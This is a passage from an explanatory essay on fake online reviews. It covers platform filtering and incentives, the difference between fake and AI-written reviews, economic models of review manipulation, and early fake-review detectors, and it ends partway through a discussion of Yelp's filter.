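# Fake reviews, AI-written text and platforms' incentives to filter what readers like

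## How review platforms work and what counts as fake

Online reviews are ratings and comments that people post about products, shops, restaurants and tradespeople. They help online buyers, who cannot inspect the goods or meet the tradesperson first. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a study of the trade in fake reviews for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, cites surveys in which reviews strongly influence the decisions of about 70% of consumers. Good ratings are therefore worth money to sellers, and some sellers use fake reviews to get them.

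A fake review is one that does not report a genuine, independent experience, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, anyone has been able to produce a fluent review in seconds, and much of the public worry about fake reviews has shifted to machine-written ones. But a machine-written review can still report a genuine experience, so a platform that treats all such reviews as fake will remove some genuine ones.

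### From submission to search result

Posting a review can take almost no effort. Since 2019 Amazon has let buyers leave a star rating without text, so a program that looks for suspicious writing has nothing to examine. Many platforms also record purchases or visits, and a review linked to one of these records is called verified. Verification shows that a transaction took place, but the reviewer may have been reimbursed or the opinion may be insincere.

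Reviews then pass through the filter, which is a platform's whole system for removing, hiding or down-ranking them. It includes detectors, which are programs that classify a text, account or product as suspect, as well as human investigators and complaints from users. Trustpilot, a site where customers review companies, told TechInformed that automated systems screen every review before it becomes visible. Yelp, which hosts reviews of local businesses, evaluates each review on hundreds of signals of quality, reliability and user activity. Users submitted about 22 million reviews to Yelp in 2025, and its software recommended about 70% of them. The filter held back more than a quarter, with 17% not recommended by the software and 11% removed by the company. Reviewers took down the remaining 2% themselves.

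Outsiders can't see many of the signals that platforms use to detect fake reviews. Amazon, for example, checks whether a seller has been paying for advertisements, because a campaign can bring in a burst of honest reviews. The text of those reviews wouldn't show that a campaign had caused the burst.

The reviews that remain go into a star rating, which is often not a plain average. In 2015, GeekWire reported that Amazon had begun to take account of a review's age, its helpful votes and whether the reviewer had bought the product. Amazon still gives extra weight to recent reviews and verified purchases. Ratings can also affect where a product appears in search results, so a fake review can influence shoppers who never read it. *Fake reviews* (2025), guidance from Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, lists both sales and rankings among the things a fake positive review can boost.

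Platforms have also started adding their own text. Amazon and Trustpilot both show AI-generated summaries of the reviews on a page. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) distinguishes this platform-made text from reviews that people write with AI help. A summary can repeat claims from any fake reviews that the filter missed.

### Who pays the platform

Reviews are free to read. Platforms earn their money largely from the businesses being reviewed, and how those businesses pay varies by platform.

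Outside sellers on Amazon pay it fixed fees, a percentage of sales or some combination of charges, and many also buy advertising. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Digital Commerce 360, Amazon took in $46.5 billion from services to these sellers and another $19.6 billion from advertising. The first figure includes fees for storing and shipping sellers' goods as well as commissions. If a fake five-star review persuades a shopper to buy, Amazon collects the same percentage as it would on an honest sale. But fake reviews also lead to returns and make some shoppers stop trusting the ratings, so the net effect on Amazon has to be measured.

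Yelp sells advertising to the local businesses that its users review. Advertising made up about 95% of the $1.465 billion in revenue that Yelp (2026) reported for 2025. An average of 509,000 business locations paid for it each month in the third quarter of 2026, according to the latest count from Yelp (2026). Yelp earns no commission on the extra diners that fake praise brings to a restaurant. It sells advertisers the attention of people who trust its pages, which gives it a reason to filter reviews. But a business whose reviews are filtered out is also a potential advertiser. Yelp says that its recommendation software applies the same rules to every business and that no employee can override it for an individual one.

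Trustpilot sells businesses subscriptions that include tools for analysing their reviews and following them up with customers. Its *Results for the year ended 31 December 2025* (2026) reported 27,362 paying businesses and revenue of $261.1 million. The conflict of interest is plainest here, because strict filtering might drive away subscribers that fake their own praise. Trustpilot says that it moderates paying and non-paying businesses by the same standards, but outsiders cannot easily check this because they do not see what the company removes.

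### Fake and machine-written are separate questions

Regulators define a fake review by the experience behind it, not the tool used to write it. British law, as the CMA explains it, treats a review as fake if it "purports to be, but is not, based on a person's genuine experience". The business's opinion of the review is irrelevant. The reviewer also does not need to have paid. Someone who received the product as a gift, or who left a hotel early because it felt unsafe, can still write a genuine review.

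The US Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), which took effect that October, covers reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what happened when they did. NutraIngredients' *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials* (2024) gives AI-generated fakes as the example of reviews by someone who does not exist.

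Paid reviews by real customers are harder to classify. Suppose a seller asks people to buy a product with their own money and promises to reimburse them once they post a positive review. The reviewers are real and have the product. British law has a separate category for reviews that conceal an incentive, and Which?, the UK consumer organisation, classes incentivised reviews as "misleading" rather than "fake". But an opinion is not independent if the refund depends on it, and shoppers can't tell that it does. The definition of a fake review should therefore include the word "independent". An openly declared incentive is different because readers can allow for it, and the CMA permits it as long as the experience is real.

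An AI-written review is one whose text came mostly from a language model. It may be honest or fake. The two questions, who wrote the text and whether the experience was real and independent, make four cases. Imagine them for the same electric kettle:

| Who wrote the text | Honest | Fake |
|---|---|---|
| A person | A buyer uses the kettle for a month and types that the lid sticks. | A buyer types five stars and a line of praise because the seller has promised a refund for it. |
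| A language model | A buyer with shaky English gives a chatbot notes about the sticking lid and posts the tidy paragraph that comes back. | The seller has a chatbot produce fifty happy customers and posts them from fifty accounts. |

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would misclassify two of the four cases. It would flag the genuine review from the buyer with shaky English and pass the fake one from the buyer waiting for a refund. Purchase verification also fails in the refund case, because the reviewer did buy the kettle. On Amazon, the fake review may therefore count for more in the star rating.

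Platforms disagree about whether honest customers may use a chatbot to write reviews. Amazon and Trustpilot said in ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* that they allow AI-assisted reviews that reflect a genuine experience. Yelp requires people to write their own. The numbers that platforms publish therefore depend on their rules. Yelp said it filtered nearly 500,000 reviews in 2025 because it suspected they were AI-generated, which would break its rule, but an unknown share of them may have come from real customers.

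The Transparency Company, which makes software for finding fake reviews, analysed 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services in 2024. ABC News reported that it judged nearly 14% of them, about ten million, likely to be fake, and was highly confident that 2.3 million were partly or entirely AI-generated. Even if all 2.3 million were fake, they would make up less than a quarter of the suspected fakes, so on these figures a filter that looked only for AI writing would have missed most of them. The true share could be higher, because the company may well have missed AI text that it was less sure about.

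### Why nobody knows how many there are

A fake-review detector's recall is the share of all fakes that it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of honest reviews that it wrongly flags. Its makers can usually raise recall by having it flag reviews more readily, but it then flags more honest reviews too. Precision is the share of flagged reviews that are fake, which is what matters to someone whose review has just disappeared. It depends on prevalence, the share of all submitted reviews that are fake. Where fakes are rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate can flag more honest reviews than fake ones.

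All of these require knowing which reviews are fake, but nobody has that information. The deal that makes a review fake is usually made off the platform, often in a private social media group. The platform sees an account and a purchase, but not the refund that follows. Outsiders see even less. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, had data on 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews but could not estimate how much AI-generated activity the platform received, because they could seldom observe AI authorship directly and their data did not include the reviews Trustpilot had removed.

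Platforms' own totals do not show how common fake reviews are, because they count only the fakes that platforms detect. Trustpilot identified 7.4% of the reviews submitted to it in 2024 as fake, up from 6.1% the year before, according to company figures reported in TechInformed. The increase could mean more faking, better detection or both.

One substitute researchers use is to plant fake reviews. The consumer group Which? added an invented business to Google, used a review broker to get fake reviews for it, and watched which ones got through. Because the tester knows these reviews are fake, the method gives a fair estimate of recall for that kind of fake on that day. It doesn't measure how common fake reviews are or how often the same filter wrongly flags honest reviews.

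A second substitute is to treat the platform's filter decisions as the truth. This supplies millions of labels, but they are unreliable because Yelp's software also declines to recommend reviews that contain too little detail, which doesn't make them fake. *Auditing Yelp’s Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness* (Singhal and Pacheco, 2025) found that reviews by less-established users were disproportionately classified as not recommended. Newcomers may write more fake reviews, or the software may penalize users with few friends and reviews on the site. In either case, a detector trained on these decisions will copy them.

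The third method is to watch the purchase of reviews as it happens, by following the groups in which sellers recruit reviewers. Yelp found more than 1,100 groups, posts or individuals attempting to trade or pay for reviews in 2025. This method gives the best evidence of the three on who cheats, because it directly identifies review buyers, the sellers that pay for fake reviews of their own products. It does not always reveal which of a product's reviews the seller paid for, and it misses anyone who recruits out of sight.

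### What it means for readers to prefer a review

The claim that readers like synthetic reviews has measurement trouble of its own, because "like" can refer to at least three things.

Helpfulness votes are the easiest data to collect on which reviews readers like. Yelp and Amazon let readers mark a review as useful or helpful, and researchers can count these votes. But readers can only vote for reviews they see, and Amazon has used votes to help decide which reviews to show, so a review that gets votes early can be seen by more readers and get more votes.

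In a blind comparison, readers judge texts without being told who or what wrote them, which isolates the effect of the writing. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) uses blind judgements to test authenticity, and finds that neither people nor machines can distinguish AI-written fake product reviews from real ones. This doesn't show which reviews readers prefer, and people may judge reviews differently when they are shopping than in a laboratory.

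Purchases are the measure of reader preference most closely tied to the platform's earnings. However, they measure whether a review persuaded shoppers rather than whether shoppers were satisfied with the product. If someone buys a bad kettle because of a wonderful review, the purchase still counts as a preference for that review.

These measures can give conflicting results. In *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, Knight, Bart and Yang (2025) ran a commercial AI-text detector on Yelp and Amazon reviews. Reviews in which it detected AI use had fewer "useful" votes on Yelp and fewer "helpful" votes on Amazon, by 16.6% and 14.2% of a standard deviation (the typical spread between reviews). But in an experiment by the same researchers, readers who believed that AI-written reviews came from people rated them no lower than human ones. Believing that a machine had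 written a review lowered readers' ratings, but this effect largely disappeared when the researchers described the review as based on a verified experience. Readers seem to have been bothered mostly by the suspicion that the review wasn't based on a real experience.

The field data end in 2023 and depend on a detector that makes mistakes, so the size of the penalty is somewhat uncertain. Max Spero, who runs the detection company Pangram Labs, told ABC News that some AI-generated reviews had even risen to the top of Amazon's review results because they were so detailed and seemed so well thought out. A few such successes are consistent with an average penalty, and they may matter more to people who buy reviews.

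How much fake reviews matter depends partly on whether platforms have reason to remove reviews that readers like, and whether they can find the fakes. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in letting fake reviews stay up, Osborne reports. The investigation continues, and the Bureau has made no finding.

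## 2006 to 2016: economists work out who fakes reviews and why

In theory, fake reviews can make ratings more useful to shoppers. Dellarocas (2006), in *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums*, modelled sellers that spend money on anonymous praise for their own products. In his model, ratings become more informative if better sellers fake more than worse ones, and less informative if worse sellers fake more.

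Suppose honest buyers would give a good kettle 4.0 stars on average and a bad one 3.5. With only a handful of reviews each, the bad kettle could easily come out ahead by luck. If the good kettle's maker buys enough fakes to raise its rating by 0.6, and the bad kettle's maker raises its rating by only 0.1, the gap doubles to a full star and luck is much less likely to reverse it. Both ratings are inflated, but shoppers who expect inflation can allow for it. If only the bad kettle's maker buys fakes, and they add half a star, both kettles show 4.0 and shoppers can't use the ratings to tell them apart.

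Dellarocas's condition for the helpful case is that extra faking is worth more to a high-quality seller than to a low-quality one, after subtracting the cost of the fakes. The seller's payoff is then "supermodular" in quality and faking. If q is quality, a is the amount of faking and π is the payoff after that cost, the condition is ∂²π/∂q∂a > 0. In the harmful case the sign is reversed, and the payoff is "submodular".

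Either good or bad sellers could plausibly fake the most reviews. Suppose sales depend on the displayed rating and every seller pays the same price for fakes. If the top few search results get most of the clicks, sales may rise steeply near the top of the scale, so that an extra tenth of a star adds more sales for a kettle rated 4.5 than for one rated 3.0. Good sellers then fake most. But if shoppers will buy anything above four stars, the good kettle's maker has little to gain from fakes and the bad kettle's maker has much more.

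Mayzlin (2006), in *Promotional Chat on the Internet*, modelled competing firms that post disguised promotion among real customers' messages. In the model, firms with inferior products spend more on this promotion. It harms shoppers, who cannot tell it from honest opinion and so make worse choices than they would without it. Online opinion can still be informative enough to be worth following, and the harm shrinks as more honest customers post.

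Dellarocas also found that, in a broad class of settings, every type of seller would be better off if nobody could fake reviews, provided honest reviews are precise enough. But shoppers expect some inflation and mark every rating down for it, so a seller that stops faking alone looks worse than it is. Dellarocas called this a "rat race". Filters help by making each fake more expensive, and as the number of reviews grows, sellers have more to gain from good filters than shoppers do. A platform's paying businesses might therefore collectively want a strict filter, even if each would like an exemption from it.

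### How fakes blend in

These early models are mainly about how much to fake. Later theorists also asked what rating a fake review should give. Their papers came out after 2016, but they work out the logic needed to interpret the earlier evidence.

In *Fake Reviews*, Glazer, Herrera and Perry (2021) modelled a site on which one review appears in each period, either genuine or fake. Readers don't know which, but they still learn something useful in every period, though more slowly than they would without fakes. An earlier version, *Fake Persuasion*, found that fakers push beliefs in the direction they want, but information still accumulates as long as some reviews are honest.

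They also find, more discouragingly, that any attempt by the platform to manipulate the reviews is counterproductive. *Suspicious Perfection* (2026), a later paper on rewards for high ratings, summarises the finding more narrowly, as showing that filtering or garbling the reviews cannot make readers better off within that model. This probably matters less for real filters, because they can use information readers don't have. A platform that knows only what its readers know can do little by hiding reviews except throw information away, but Amazon knows who bought the product and whether the seller was advertising that week.

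Knapp (2026), in *Fake reviews and naive consumers*, added readers who don't know that fakes exist. In his model a product's quality is a number between 0 and 1, and so is a review. Honest reviewers report the true quality. Fake reviewers don't know the quality and only want a sale. Naive readers believe whatever they read, while aware readers know that some reviews are fake but not which ones. An aware reader who sees a review of m estimates the quality like this:

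estimate = Pr(fake given m) × average quality + Pr(honest given m) × m

A fake review contains no information about the product, so if a review is fake, the reader's best guess is the average quality of all products. Suppose that average is 0.5, the review's rating is 0.9 and there is a 40% chance that it is fake. A reader who accounts for this estimates the quality at 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74, while a naive reader believes 0.9. If half of all readers are naive, the average estimate is 0.82.

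The faker wants to make that average as high as possible. Readers buy if their estimate is higher than the value of their next-best option, which Knapp assumes is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An average estimate of 0.82 therefore means an 82% chance of a sale.

The 40% can't just be assumed, however, because it depends on what fakers do. If every faker posted a perfect 1.0, aware readers would learn to ignore every 1.0, and a faker would do better with 0.95. If they all moved to 0.95, aware readers would learn to ignore that too. The only stable outcome is for fakers to spread their reviews over a range, from some threshold c up to 1, in such a way that every rating in the range is equally persuasive on average. If ν is the share of readers who are naive, this requires

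Pr(fake given m) = (m − c) / [(1 − ν) × (m − average quality)]

for every review above c. Knapp illustrates the case in which half of reviewers are fake, half of readers are naive and all levels of quality are equally common. Solving his equations for that case puts c at about 0.76 and gives these values:

| Review | Chance that it is fake | Aware reader's estimate | Naive reader's estimate | Average |
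|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 29% | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 71% | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 97% | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

An aware reader can completely trust any review score below 0.76, because no faker would bother to post one. Above that, the higher the score, the less she thinks of the product. A perfect score is almost useless to her, because almost everyone who posts one is a faker targeting naive readers.

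So a faker may benefit from toning down the praise or mentioning a small flaw. A filter that catches only gushing reviews will miss some fakes from the start and give fakers another reason to write moderate ones.

### Why warning readers helps some and hurts others

In Knapp's model, warning people about fake reviews helps those who hear the warning, because they no longer believe every review. The warning also changes what fakers write, which affects everyone else.

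When fewer readers are naive, fakers post milder reviews. In the example above, if the share of naive readers fell from half to almost none, the threshold would drop from about 0.76 to about 0.59. The few readers who were still naive would gain, since the fakes they believed would be less exaggerated. Readers who were aware all along would lose, because they could trust reviews only up to about 0.59 instead of 0.76, and fakes would be harder to tell from honest praise.

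Knapp proves that the gains outweigh the losses when nearly all readers are naive and when hardly any are. For cases in between, he has only numerical results, in which the gains generally outweigh the losses too.

This depends on readers being unsure whether a given reviewer is biased. Knapp contrasts it with a 2007 model by Kartik and colleagues, in which every sender is biased and readers who are aware of the bias know exactly how to correct for it. In that model, naive readers limit exaggeration, because readers who believe too much act in ways that even the sender doesn't want. Warning some naive readers therefore increases exaggeration, which hurts the rest. Knapp's assumption fits reviews better, since many reviewers are honest and readers can't tell which.

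Honest reviewers might adapt too. In Knapp's model, those who know about fakes and want to help shoppers mark excellent products down to the threshold, because higher praise would look fake. Fakers then have to lower their ratings too. Under fairly strict conditions, this protects shoppers as much as making every reader aware of fakes would. If a quarter of reviewers are fake, for example, fewer than a third of readers can be naive.

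Knapp argues that platforms which profit from sales have little reason to warn readers about fake reviews, and that this may explain why Amazon publicises its fight against fakes but does little to tell shoppers that fakes remain common. Readers who already know have no reason to warn others either, because they would lose by it. He concludes that policymakers should issue the warning.

All this is still theory. The model leaves out prices, and its main version has one reader looking at one review. Knapp suggests testing whether ratings fell after Amazon began to label verified purchases, which reminded shoppers that other reviews might not be genuine. But he couldn't establish exactly when Amazon introduced the labels.

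### Hotels with and without a booking requirement

In February 2004, an error on Amazon's Canadian site revealed the identities of its book reviewers, some of whom were the books' own authors and publishers. Researchers couldn't rely on such errors, so they needed a way to study faking without knowing which reviews were fake.

*Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared hotel reviews on two travel sites. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through the site in the past six months. Posting a fake review on Expedia therefore meant paying for a room with a credit card that the site could trace. In October 2011 the researchers collected about 350,000 reviews from TripAdvisor and 124,000 from Expedia, covering 2,931 American hotels that appeared on both sites.

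TripAdvisor's reviewers gave the average hotel 3.52 stars, against 3.95 on Expedia, but this difference wasn't evidence of faking by itself, because the two sites may have had different kinds of reviewers. So the researchers measured the gap between each hotel's reviews on the two sites, and tested whether it was larger where somebody had more to gain from faking reviews, or less to lose.

They expected small owners to fake reviews the most, because a fake review helps one hotel, but if TripAdvisor catches the owner, all of the owner's hotels can suffer. This happened to the Lynch Hotel Group in Ireland. After it emerged that an executive at its Clare Inn had solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning badge on that hotel and removed reviews from others in the group, even though the hotels didn't share a brand name.

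In the researchers' model, a hotel's best level of fake self-praise is p / (2δt), where p is its price, δ is the damage it suffers if caught, and t measures how strongly customers prefer one hotel over another for reasons other than quality. Doubling the damage therefore halves the amount of faking. The same formula, with a separate figure for the damage, covers fake attacks on a competitor. Shoppers in the model see through the faking perfectly and choose exactly as they would without it. As in Dellarocas's rat race, hotels still have to fake, because one that didn't would look terrible.

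The hotels' neighbours provided the clearest evidence. Compared with an isolated hotel, a hotel with another one within half a kilometre had a share of one- and two-star reviews that was 1.9 percentage points higher on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia. Who owned the neighbour made a large difference:

- If the neighbour was a chain hotel with a small owner, the increase was 3.0 points.
- If it was an independent hotel with a small owner, the increase was 4.7 points.
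- If it was a chain hotel that belonged to a company with many hotels, the increase was only about 0.4 points.

These are big effects, given that one- and two-star reviews made up 25% of the average hotel's reviews on TripAdvisor.

Hotels also seem to have praised themselves. Relative to Expedia, the share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor was 2.4 percentage points higher for independent hotels than for chain hotels, and 3.1 points lower for hotels whose owners had many properties than for those whose owners had few.

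For an average hotel with 120 TripAdvisor reviews, this means about seven more fake positive reviews if it is independent and has a small owner than if it belongs to a chain and has a large owner. It also means about six more fake negative reviews if the hotel is next door to an independent hotel with a small owner than if it has no neighbour.

A serious worry about the five-star results is that TripAdvisor's users may simply like independent hotels more than the other site's users do. When the researchers took account of each hotel's age, class, location and facilities, the estimated effects of independence and ownership on five-star reviews fell by about half, so other, unmeasured differences might explain some of the rest. When they also allowed for users' tastes in particular hotel brands, the effect of being independent was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, but the effect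 of ownership remained.

The neighbour results are much harder to explain by differences in users' tastes. TripAdvisor's users would have to dislike a hotel more than Expedia's users did because of who owned the one next door, which guests usually can't see. Those results also barely changed when the researchers allowed for tastes in brands. Replacing Expedia with a third site, Orbitz, gave similar patterns, though some were weaker.

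Mayzlin and colleagues compared the TripAdvisor reviews of hotels with the most reason to fake and those with the least. This comparison misses any faking that all hotels did equally, so it does not show how many reviews were fake in total. The figures of seven and six are differences between hotels, and the true totals could be much higher. The researchers also could not tell whether the fakes changed anyone's booking.

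They concluded that verification limits fake reviews, but noted that it also reduces the number of reviews a site collects. The average hotel had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor and only 42 on Expedia. TripAdvisor's reach may account for part of that difference, but a site that only accepts reviews from people who booked through it certainly turns away some honest guests who booked elsewhere.

### The reviews that Yelp filtered out

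In *Fake It till you make it*, Luca and Zervas (2016) studied restaurant reviews on Yelp, using those that Yelp's software had marked suspicious as a proxy for fakes. These made up roughly 16% of all the restaurant reviews. They were more extreme than the rest, both positive and negative, and had become much more common over time.

A restaurant was more likely to have suspicious favourable reviews when its reputation was weak, either because it had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. A fake review changes the average more when there are few others. One fake five-star review raises a three-star average to 3.33 if the restaurant has five reviews, but to barely more than 3.00 if it has five hundred.

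When competition increased, restaurants became more likely to receive fake negative reviews, which is consistent with what happened to hotels with close neighbours. Chain restaurants faked less, as chain hotels did. Luca and Zervas point out that chains benefit less from Yelp, presumably because diners already know what they will get. Mayzlin and colleagues had stressed that chains have more to lose. Both explanations are probably true, but the lower rate of faking among chains is not enough to determine which matters more.

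Filtered reviews are an imperfect proxy for fake ones because Yelp's filter also holds back honest reviews, so the 16% figure doesn't measure how common fakes are. The filter may also penalise new reviewers. If it does, and restaurants with weak reputations attract more of them, those restaurants will seem to cheat more even if they don't. During the same years, computer scientists were trying to work out how the filter worked.

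Luca and Zervas therefore checked their results against a separate set of businesses that a Yelp sting had caught soliciting fake reviews. This evidence doesn't depend on how the filter classified each review, and it supported the main findings. But a sting can only catch businesses that seek fake reviews from others, so it misses owners who write their own.

The Yelp results also bear on the disagreement of 2006. If restaurants fake more after bad reviews, that fits Mayzlin's model, where inferior sellers cheat most, better than the case where fakes help buyers. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a restaurant's reputation may not match its quality. A restaurant with few reviews may be new and excellent, and its fakes might even help diners find it.

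The finding that suspicious reviews are extreme doesn't rule out Knapp's idea that fakes blend in, either. In his model, too, fakers post the highest ratings most often, at least when quality is evenly spread. A filter is also most likely to miss moderate fakes, so a study that relies on the filter will tend to overstate how extreme fakes are.

By 2016, economists had good reason to think that businesses fake reviews when it is profitable. Faking offers more to businesses with weak reputations or close rivals, and owners of many properties have more to lose from it. Requiring a purchase looked like a sensible defence because it made each fake review cost money. A hotel that wanted to fake a review of a nearby rival had to pay for a room there. But a seller faking praise of its own product gets most of the purchase price back, and it can refund a real customer who posts the review on its behalf.

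## 2007 to 2015: the first detectors and the gap between laboratory and platform

Computer scientists built the first fake-review detectors between 2007 and 2015, when people still wrote nearly all reviews themselves. The programs were simple by today's standards. The main obstacle, which remains today, was that nobody knew for certain which reviews were fake. Researchers tried three ways of getting around this.

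### Copied reviews on Amazon

Jindal and Liu published the first attempt to detect fake reviews in *Review Spam Detection* (2007) and described the work more fully in *Opinion Spam and Analysis* (2008). They had collected 5.8 million Amazon reviews by 2.14 million reviewers, and began by reading a large number of them to pick out the fakes. They couldn't do it reliably, because anyone who takes a little care can write a fake that looks like any other review.

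Jindal and Liu could detect copying. They split each review into overlapping pairs of neighbouring words, then divided the number of pairs two reviews shared by the number of distinct pairs across both. For example, "the lid sticks a little" and "the lid sticks a lot" share three of five pairs, so they are 60% similar. Jindal and Liu counted two reviews as duplicates if they were at least 90% similar.

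The study treated a duplicate review as fake if it came from a different account, or from the same account on a different product. It didn't count repeats by one account on one product, since the customer might have submitted the review twice by accident. This left 55,319 supposed fakes, a little under 1% of all the reviews. In more than nine out of ten of them, one account had posted the same text on different products, which some people may have done out of laziness rather than dishonesty.

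Jindal and Liu then trained a detector on reviews of manufactured goods, using 4,488 duplicates as the fakes and about 218,500 other reviews as the honest ones. It estimated each review's probability of being fake from 36 features, which fell into three groups:

- **The review:** its length, rating and helpful votes, how early it appeared, how far its rating was from the product's average, and how often it used capitals, numerals, the brand name and words of praise or criticism.
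- **The reviewer:** the average and spread of the person's ratings, and how often the person was the first or only reviewer of a product.
- **The product:** its price, sales rank, and the average and spread of its ratings.

None of these features measured copying directly. Given one random duplicate and one random other review, the detector ranked the duplicate as more suspicious 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only the text features, the figure was 63%. In the 2007 version, a separate program that used only the words had precision and recall of only around 4% to 5%.

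Jindal and Liu wanted the detector to find fakes that weren't copies, but they had no known examples to test it on. Instead, they checked whether it gave high scores to reviews that looked suspicious for other reasons, and it did for some of them. Among reviews by people who had reviewed several products of one brand and rated them all well below average, 44% ranked in the most suspicious tenth. But reviews with unusually high ratings scored as less suspicious than average, and Jindal and Liu inferred that they were less likely to be fake. Sellers have good reason to buy praise, though, so it's at least as plausible that a detector trained on duplicates couldn't detect it.

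They also found that helpful votes did not indicate which reviews were fake. Reviews whose votes were all favourable were spread across the suspicion ranking much like reviews with no favourable votes. If the detector was roughly accurate, readers found fake reviews about as helpful as honest ones.

Duplicates are the easiest fakes to find, because a platform only has to compare texts, but a faker can easily avoid them by spending a few minutes rewording each review. Jindal and Liu hoped that their duplicates were a fairly good sample of fakes in general. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, thought that unlikely and pointed out that ordinary plagiarism software might catch duplicates anyway.

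### Hotel reviews written to order

Ott and colleagues got around the problem by commissioning their own fakes. They chose the 20 Chicago hotels with the most reviews on TripAdvisor and hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anonymous workers do small paid tasks. Each worker saw a hotel's name and website, and had to imagine working in its marketing department for a boss who wanted a fake customer review that was positive and sounded realistic. Workers were paid one dollar and could write only one review each. In about two weeks the researchers had 400 reviews, 20 for each hotel, averaging 116 words.

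For comparison, they needed honest reviews of the same hotels. They started with all 6,977 TripAdvisor reviews of them and kept only five-star reviews in English that were at least 150 characters long. They also dropped reviews by first-time reviewers, who seemed more likely to be fakers. From the 2,124 that remained, they picked 400, again 20 per hotel, with lengths similar to those of the fakes. They couldn't verify that these were honest, but very popular hotels have less to gain from faking.

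Three students then tried to tell the two kinds apart in a sample of 160 reviews, half of them fake. They were right 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1% of the time, and only the first did clearly better than guessing. All three called too few reviews fake. The second student labeled fewer than 12% as fake and caught only 19% of the fakes.

The detector worked from single words and pairs of neighbouring words. During training, it gave each a positive or negative weight, according to whether it was more typical of honest reviews or of fakes. To classify a new review, it added up the weights of the words and pairs in it and checked whether the total was above or below zero. Ott and colleagues tested it only on hotels left out of the training data, so it couldn't succeed by memorising facts about a particular hotel.

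The detector was right 89.6% of the time. Adding 80 measures of psychological and grammatical style raised this to 89.8%, which wasn't a significant improvement. A detector using only those measures was right 76.8% of the time.

The weights made sense too. Honest reviewers wrote more about the room and where things were, using words like "bathroom", "small", "floor" and "location". The hired writers, who had probably never been inside, wrote more about why they were supposedly there, using words like "husband", "business" and "vacation". They also used "I" more often, although earlier research had found that liars avoid it. Ott and colleagues suspected that the writers were trying to sound more credible by emphasizing their own presence.

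The detector's accuracy of nearly 90% was measured on a test set in which half of the reviews were fake. It caught 90% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 11% of the honest reviews. At the same rates, on a site where one review in twenty is fake, it would catch 45 of the 50 fakes in every 1,000 reviews but also flag about 105 honest ones, so only about 30% of the reviews it flagged would be fake. Even that figure assumes that fakers on real sites write like the hired workers.

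### The same method on Yelp's filtered reviews

Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues tried the method on a real platform in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?* (2013). Yelp lets visitors see the reviews its filter holds back, so the researchers could collect both filtered and unfiltered reviews. They had about 64,000 reviews of 85 hotels and 130 restaurants in the Chicago area, and Yelp had filtered about 14% of the reviews. They treated the filtered reviews as fake and the rest as honest.

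They first repeated the experiment on the hired workers' reviews and got 88.8% accuracy, so their version of the detector worked. Then they trained and tested it on Yelp reviews of popular hotels, using only four- and five-star reviews to match the original conditions. They had 416 filtered reviews, about as many as the 400 commissioned fakes, and compared them with an equal number of unfiltered ones. Accuracy was 67.6% with single words and 64.9% when they added word pairs. Results for restaurant reviews were similar, with accuracy of at most 68.5%.

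Detectors trained on the hired workers' fakes did even worse on Yelp. In three versions of this test, they were right 52.7% to 54.9% of the time, little better than chance.

So the researchers turned to what the reviewers did. They compared people who had at least one filtered review with people who had none, on five measures:

- **Most reviews in one day:** 75% of those with a filtered review had posted six or more in a day. Of the others, 90% had never posted more than three.
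- **Share of positive reviews:** 85% of those with a filtered review gave four or five stars more than 80% of the time. The others varied much more.
- **Average length:** most of those with a filtered review averaged no more than 135 words, while 92% of the others averaged over 200.
- **Rating deviation:** most of those with a filtered review were, on average, at least 2.5 stars away from other people's ratings of the same business. Most of the others stayed within 0.6.
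- **Self-similarity:** on a scale from 0 to 1, 70% of those with a filtered review had written two reviews with a similarity above 0.3. For 70% of the others, no two reviews were more than 0.18 alike.

A detector that used only these five measures was right about 83% of the time. The table gives the hotel results, all from tests with equal numbers of supposed fakes and honest reviews:

| Trained on | Tested on | Evidence used | Accuracy |
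|---|---|---|---|
| Hired workers' fakes | Hired workers' fakes | Words and word pairs | 88.8% |
| Yelp's filtered reviews, 4–5 stars | Yelp's filtered reviews, 4–5 stars | Words and word pairs | 64.9% |
| Hired workers' fakes | Yelp's filtered reviews, 4–5 stars | Words and word pairs | 53.1–54.9% |
| Yelp's filtered reviews | Yelp's filtered reviews | Behaviour | 83.2% |
| Yelp's filtered reviews | Yelp's filtered reviews | Behaviour, words and word pairs | 84.8% |

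For restaurants, combining behaviour and text gave 86.1% accuracy. No single measure was essential to the combined hotel detector. Removing review length lowered its accuracy the most, by about five points, while removing rating deviation lowered it by less than one point.

People who write many reviews quickly and carelessly have these habits. A real customer who posts a single review in return for a refund may have none of them.

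### Better fakers or bad labels?

Mukherjee and colleagues considered two explanations for the drop from 89% to about 67%. Either the people who write fakes on Yelp are better at it than the hired workers, or Yelp's filter is a poor guide to what is fake.

They preferred the first. Someone who earns a dollar from a stranger has little reason to try hard, but real fakers know the business and want the review to work. As evidence, the researchers compared how often each word appeared in the two kinds of review. If F(w) is a word's share of all the words in the fakes, N(w) is its share in the honest reviews and M(w) is the average of the two, the difference between the vocabularies is

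½ Σ F(w) log₂[F(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ N(w) log₂[N(w)/M(w)]

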